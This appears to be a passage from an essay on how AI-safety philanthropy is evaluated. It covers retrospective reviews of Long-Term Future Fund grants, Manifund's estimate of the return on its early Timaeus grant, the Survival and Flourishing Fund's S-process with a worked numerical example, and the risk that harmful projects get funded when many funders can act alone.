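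One reader found this hard to believe. They could immediately name five established organizations with good uses for another $10 million. They had also sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which hires people for a month or two to help distribute millions. The reader argued that Coefficient Giving could do the same if this approach works, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is doing harm and should stop if it doesn't.

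The recruiters replied that a good organization can be short of money because it wants donors other than Coefficient Giving, because the funder's staff haven't had time to look at its latest plans, or because it would use more money decently but not well enough to clear the funding bar. They also expected new staff to spend much of their time finding founders for projects that don't yet exist, which takes far longer than answering applications.

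Staff time and the funding bar both seem to matter. More grantmakers would help a group that is waiting for review but not one that falls below the bar. Spending jumped after Coefficient Giving simplified its approvals, which suggests that staff time was part of the problem, although a lower bar could also explain the jump.

A staff shortage also changes which grants look best. A $50 million grant doesn't take a thousand times as long to investigate as a $50,000 grant, so busy grantmakers have a reason to prefer large grants to groups they already know. Small, new projects then have to look for money elsewhere.

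### What happened to the small grants

Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019, which had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched Google and two online forums for each grantee and compared what he found with what he thought the fund could have expected. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

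| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere described the success rate as 30–40%. In his own table, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) met or beat expectations, and they received 41% of the money. If all six unclear grants also succeeded, 74% of the grants were successful. The 30–40% rate disappointed him, though he thought it might show that the fund was taking about the right amount of risk.

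But this scale can't show whether the fund found a hit. "More successful than expected" could describe a slightly better paper or the beginning of a major organization, and only the second would make up for many failures. A fund can also do well on this scale by having low expectations.

Grantees who had already done similar work seemed to do much better than newcomers. That supports paying people after they have shown what they can do, although some people can't afford to work unpaid first. Sempere published only two of his assessments because he thought public criticism could hurt people who had taken reasonable risks. One covered Miles, and the other covered a $50,000 grant to a community center in Moscow. Sempere doesn't speak Russian, and he relied largely on the organizer's own account.

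A later dispute shows what happens without such a review. In July 2022 the fund paid Lone Pine Games $100,000 to make a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that will let people switch it off. Almost two years later, *Review of past grants* reported no trace of the game online. The grant's main evaluator agreed that it looked bad in hindsight, but said that most early projects of this kind fail and that money had been unusually plentiful in 2022. The evaluator also told donors not to expect anything like GiveWell's rigor from anyone who funds work on the long-term future.

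A fund that expects some of its grants to fail can still record which ones do. A commenter who had looked into this in 2022 said that EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, had received about $50 million and never published an assessment of what its grants achieved. Another suggested spending 2% of the grant money on outside reviews, which would be $60,000 every three years for a fund that gives away $1 million a year. A fund could also pay in stages as projects deliver results, but a fund manager warned that agreeing on the criteria could double the time it takes to evaluate an application.

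Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, assessed the fund in 2023 and recommended it. It thought the fund attracted good applicants and had a good basic process for choosing among them. It also thought the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and took too long to answer applicants. It found no clear reason to prefer either this fund or a similar one run by Longview Philanthropy.

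These assessments covered process more than results. In *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) explains that his team had about ten researcher-days for each organization, including planning and meetings. They had access to only a few of Longview's grant files and saw just one case in which Longview had thoroughly considered a grant and turned it down. Townsend also disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund. He noted that experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, so a careful process may not be enough to tell which. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* (Giving What We Can, 2025) still listed both funds for reassessment.

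### Was Timaeus an early hit?

Manifund has tried to quantify one success. It runs a regranting program, which gives budgets to several individuals who each make grants on their own judgment. In August 2023 four of them gave $143,000 to Timaeus, then a planned six-month project to study how a model's inner workings develop during training. Timaeus raised $599,700 that year, most of it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and in June 2026 announced that it would merge into Resolution.

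Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) estimates what those early donations would be worth if Timaeus had been a startup. It credits Timaeus with 20% of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million. That is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023, so the $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million. Manifund concludes that this one grant more than repaid its regranting program, which has a budget to date of $5.2 million.

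The calculation is generous. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same share of itself every year, but leaves out how early investors' stakes shrink whenever a company sells new shares. If Timaeus had sold 20% each year, the rounds in 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have cut the early stake to about half its original size (0.8³ = 0.51), making the return 27 times and the stake worth $3.9 million. Also, $52 million of Resolution's grant is conditional. Counting only the $108 million base, the stake would be worth about $5.15 million without any shrinkage. Both figures are below the regranting budget, though a single grant that repaid most of a program would still be impressive.

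The bigger problem is that Manifund's 53-fold return measures funding rather than research results. A startup's price reflects the profits that investors expect, but Timaeus's $32 million is money that its successor, Resolution, will spend. The calculated return will be the same even if Resolution spends it all and learns nothing.

Later donors may also have relied on earlier ones. Manifund (2025) says that public comments by two of its regrantors probably helped Timaeus raise more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If so, the second grant was not an independent opinion. Suppose half of new research groups are valuable, and a careful funder backs 60% of the valuable ones and 20% of the rest. Its support raises the chance that a group is valuable from 50% to 75%. A funder that mostly follows the early donors might back 60% of the valuable groups and 45% of the rest, and its support would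 raise the chance only to 57%. By 2026 Coefficient Giving had three years of Timaeus's research to assess, so it wasn't just copying Manifund. But its staff share many assumptions with Manifund's regrantors about which research matters.

Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, claims more modestly that the first grant let the group start months earlier than it otherwise would have. Richardson (2025), in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, likewise says Manifund's regrantors were Timaeus's first funders but not its biggest. A head start of a few months may be worth far more than $143,000 if the research turns out to matter. But it is a much smaller achievement than a share of everything that followed, and the larger grant that came later that fall might have been enough to start the group.

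Manifund argues that, because giving is hits-based, a few successes can prove a program's value. DIV's researchers reasoned the same way, but they counted what people gained from things like reading glasses. Comparable evidence for Timaeus would be its theory predicting a dangerous property of a model that cheaper tests miss. Manifund would then have a strong case, whatever other donors gave.

### Curves instead of votes

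The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes the "S-process", a way to combine several people's judgments without requiring them to agree. Most of the money the fund gives away comes from Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype. In 2025 the fund used the process to recommend $34.33 million in grants, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts AI's share at 86%.

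Each of its evaluators, known as recommenders, draws a marginal value curve for every project they assess, showing how much good they think the next dollar would do given how much the project already has. Only comparisons between one person's curves matter, so the estimates are relative and don't need a unit such as lives saved. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct the next dollar. A computer then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the recommender whom the funder values most at that point and gives the money to the project where that recommender most values the next dollar.

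Here is an invented example with two recommenders, Ana and Ben, and three projects. All the curves are straight lines.

| Project | Ana's value for the first dollar | Ben's value for the first dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Theory group | 10, falling to zero at $200,000 | 0 |
| Training program | 6, falling to zero at $300,000 | 5, falling to zero at $250,000 |
| Policy group | 0 | 10, falling to zero at $200,000 |

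The funder has $250,000. He values the first dollar he gives through Ana at 10 and the first he gives through Ben at 6. The value of each additional dollar falls as he gives more, reaching zero at $250,000 for Ana and $300,000 for Ben.

1. The first $100,000 goes through Ana. By then the next dollar through her is worth 6 to the funder, the same as the first dollar through Ben.
2. The rest goes through both of them. The money runs out when Ana has directed $150,000 and Ben $100,000, and the next dollar through either is worth 4.
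3. Ana gives the theory group $80,000, which brings her value for its next dollar down to 6. She then splits her money between it and the training program, and ends with $100,000 for the first and $50,000 for the second.
4. Ben gives all $100,000 to the policy group. He values its next dollar at 5 by then, and the training program never looks better to him than that.

If the computer had averaged Ana's and Ben's curves and used the result to divide the same $250,000, the training program would have received about $112,000 and each of the others about $69,000. The training program, which both people moderately liked, would have gone from the smallest grant to the largest.

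The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) explains that the process deliberately favors projects that at least one recommender is excited about over projects that everyone likes a little. In the 2025 round, for example, three recommenders in one group directed $1,561,000 to MIRI, while six in the main group directed only $46,000. The fund also adds an artificial recommender that uses the average of everyone's curves, and this recommender directed about a tenth of the money that year.

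The curves show a funder where informed people disagree and what would change if the budget grew. But the numbers are still opinions, and the results of earlier grants affect the calculation only if the recommenders remember them and adjust their curves.

### Rewarding people who were right

Regrantors can find small projects that large funders have no time for. In 2025, 13 Manifund regrantors gave away $2 million. Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows different researchers. That is plausible for the first few grants, but part-time regrantors also tend to fund acquaintances and usually have less time to check a project.

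Some programs give more money to people whose early grants look good later. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lets "speculators" make quick grants before each round and later changes their budgets through adjustments it calls "impact futures" (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025). In 2024, these early grants covered $3.99 million of what the round later recommended and exceeded its recommendations by another $0.85 million. Speculators therefore get feedback within months, but it comes from other evaluators, who may be wrong in the same way.

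Lightcone Commons, a platform that launched in 2026 with software its team had developed for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, uses a similar method. If someone with a budget for quick grants gives a project $10,000 and the next funding round also awards it money, the $10,000 goes back into that person's budget. The platform also encourages donors to enlarge the budgets of people whose grants later look valuable. Its ordinary evaluators receive 2% of the money that donors direct on their advice, whether or not the projects succeed, so their pay depends on winning donors' trust, and accurate advice helps them do that only if donors can tell it was accurate.

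Manifund wants to let investors profit from early grants. Suppose a project costs $100,000 and has a 10% chance of success. If a later funder promises to pay $1 million for a success, an investor who funds the project now will break even on average. The later funder spends $100,000 on average, as it would by making the grant itself, plus whatever extra investors demand for taking the risk. In return, it gets the judgment of investors who lose their own money if a project fails.

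Paying for research after seeing its results works best when everyone can recognize success, as with a widely used software tool. For alignment theory, the funder would have to decide what a theory was worth before anybody knew whether it had made AI safer. Investors who backed the work early would then try to predict the funder's opinion, which isn't necessarily the same as finding good research.

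### Grants that could do harm

An investor in such a system also doesn't pay for damage. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of doing $1 million of good and a 50% chance of doing $3 million of harm. Its expected value is −$1 million, but the investor receives $1 million if it goes well and nothing if it goes badly. The investor's average return is $500,000, so they would be willing to pay $200,000 to start the project.

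The S-process has a similar weakness. In the example above, Ben valued the theory group at zero. He might have thought it was useless, or that it would help companies build dangerous AI sooner, but the group would have received $100,000 either way. Recommenders can publicly disown a grant, but Lightcone Commons gives evaluators and donors no way to block one another's grants.

The risk that a harmful project gets funded grows with the number of funders who can act alone. If ten funders each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, there is about a 65% chance that at least one will fund it. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

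Research that measures what AI can do is a hard case for funders, because governments may learn about dangers from the results, but companies may also learn what to improve, and the results may attract investment. In 2023 Open Philanthropy planned to invite proposals for such research and expected the work to speed up AI somewhat. It first asked 47 people experienced in AI risk work whether it should go ahead. Thirty replied, of whom 25 were positive or leaned that way, one leaned negative and four had no idea. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been opposed, only 18 of the 47 would have been against it.

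One critic pointed out that the survey wasn't anonymous and came from a program officer with a lot of influence over funding in the field. She had also chosen whom to ask and began her message by saying what she wanted to launch. People who hoped for a grant had a reason to be agreeable. An independent organization could have run the same survey anonymously and got more honest answers. The survey was still much better than relying on one enthusiast, and it cost very little compared with the money involved.

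### Which method suits which grant

Explicit cost-effectiveness estimates are hardest to make for new research agendas, because someone has to guess whether the theory is right and whether it would matter if it were. Judgment isn't reliable here either, since the experienced researchers in *TASTE* barely agreed about which proposals were better. When neither method can rank the proposals well, small grants chosen by several different people make more sense than a long search for the best proposal. Before making a grant, each grantmaker can write down what a promising result would look like after a year. Funding can then increase in stages, though evaluators may still disagree about a group after many years of work, as those in the S-process do about MIRI.

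A funder can easily expect too much from a proven group's record. Suppose a group with $10 million produced five tools that laboratories use, or one for every $2 million. With another $25 million it produces five more. The average cost is then $3.5 million per tool, but the new ones cost $5 million each, and that is the figure to compare with other grants. An explicit estimate helps because it makes the funder ask what the extra money will buy. For Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, the funder would ask what the added employees will find out that the current ones wouldn't. The funder's staff still have to judge how much the extra findings are worth.

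Explicit estimates work best for training programs. A funder knows what a program costs and can find out within a few years how many graduates work in the field. To learn how many would have done so anyway, it could follow applicants who narrowly missed a place, or admit borderline applicants at random and follow both those admitted and those rejected. This would show fairly well whether one fellowship adds more researchers per dollar than a similar one. It wouldn't show whether a researcher is worth more than a year of computing power for Resolution, and the results of the numerical models of student programs changed enormously with assumptions about which research is relevant.

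Before funding work that might speed up dangerous capabilities, a funder should write down a rough estimate of the harm. Open Philanthropy never published such an estimate for its OpenAI grant. Neither the person who found the project nor a colleague with 12 days to approve it is well placed to make the estimate. A slow review does more harm when time is short, but so does a mistake that speeds up AI.
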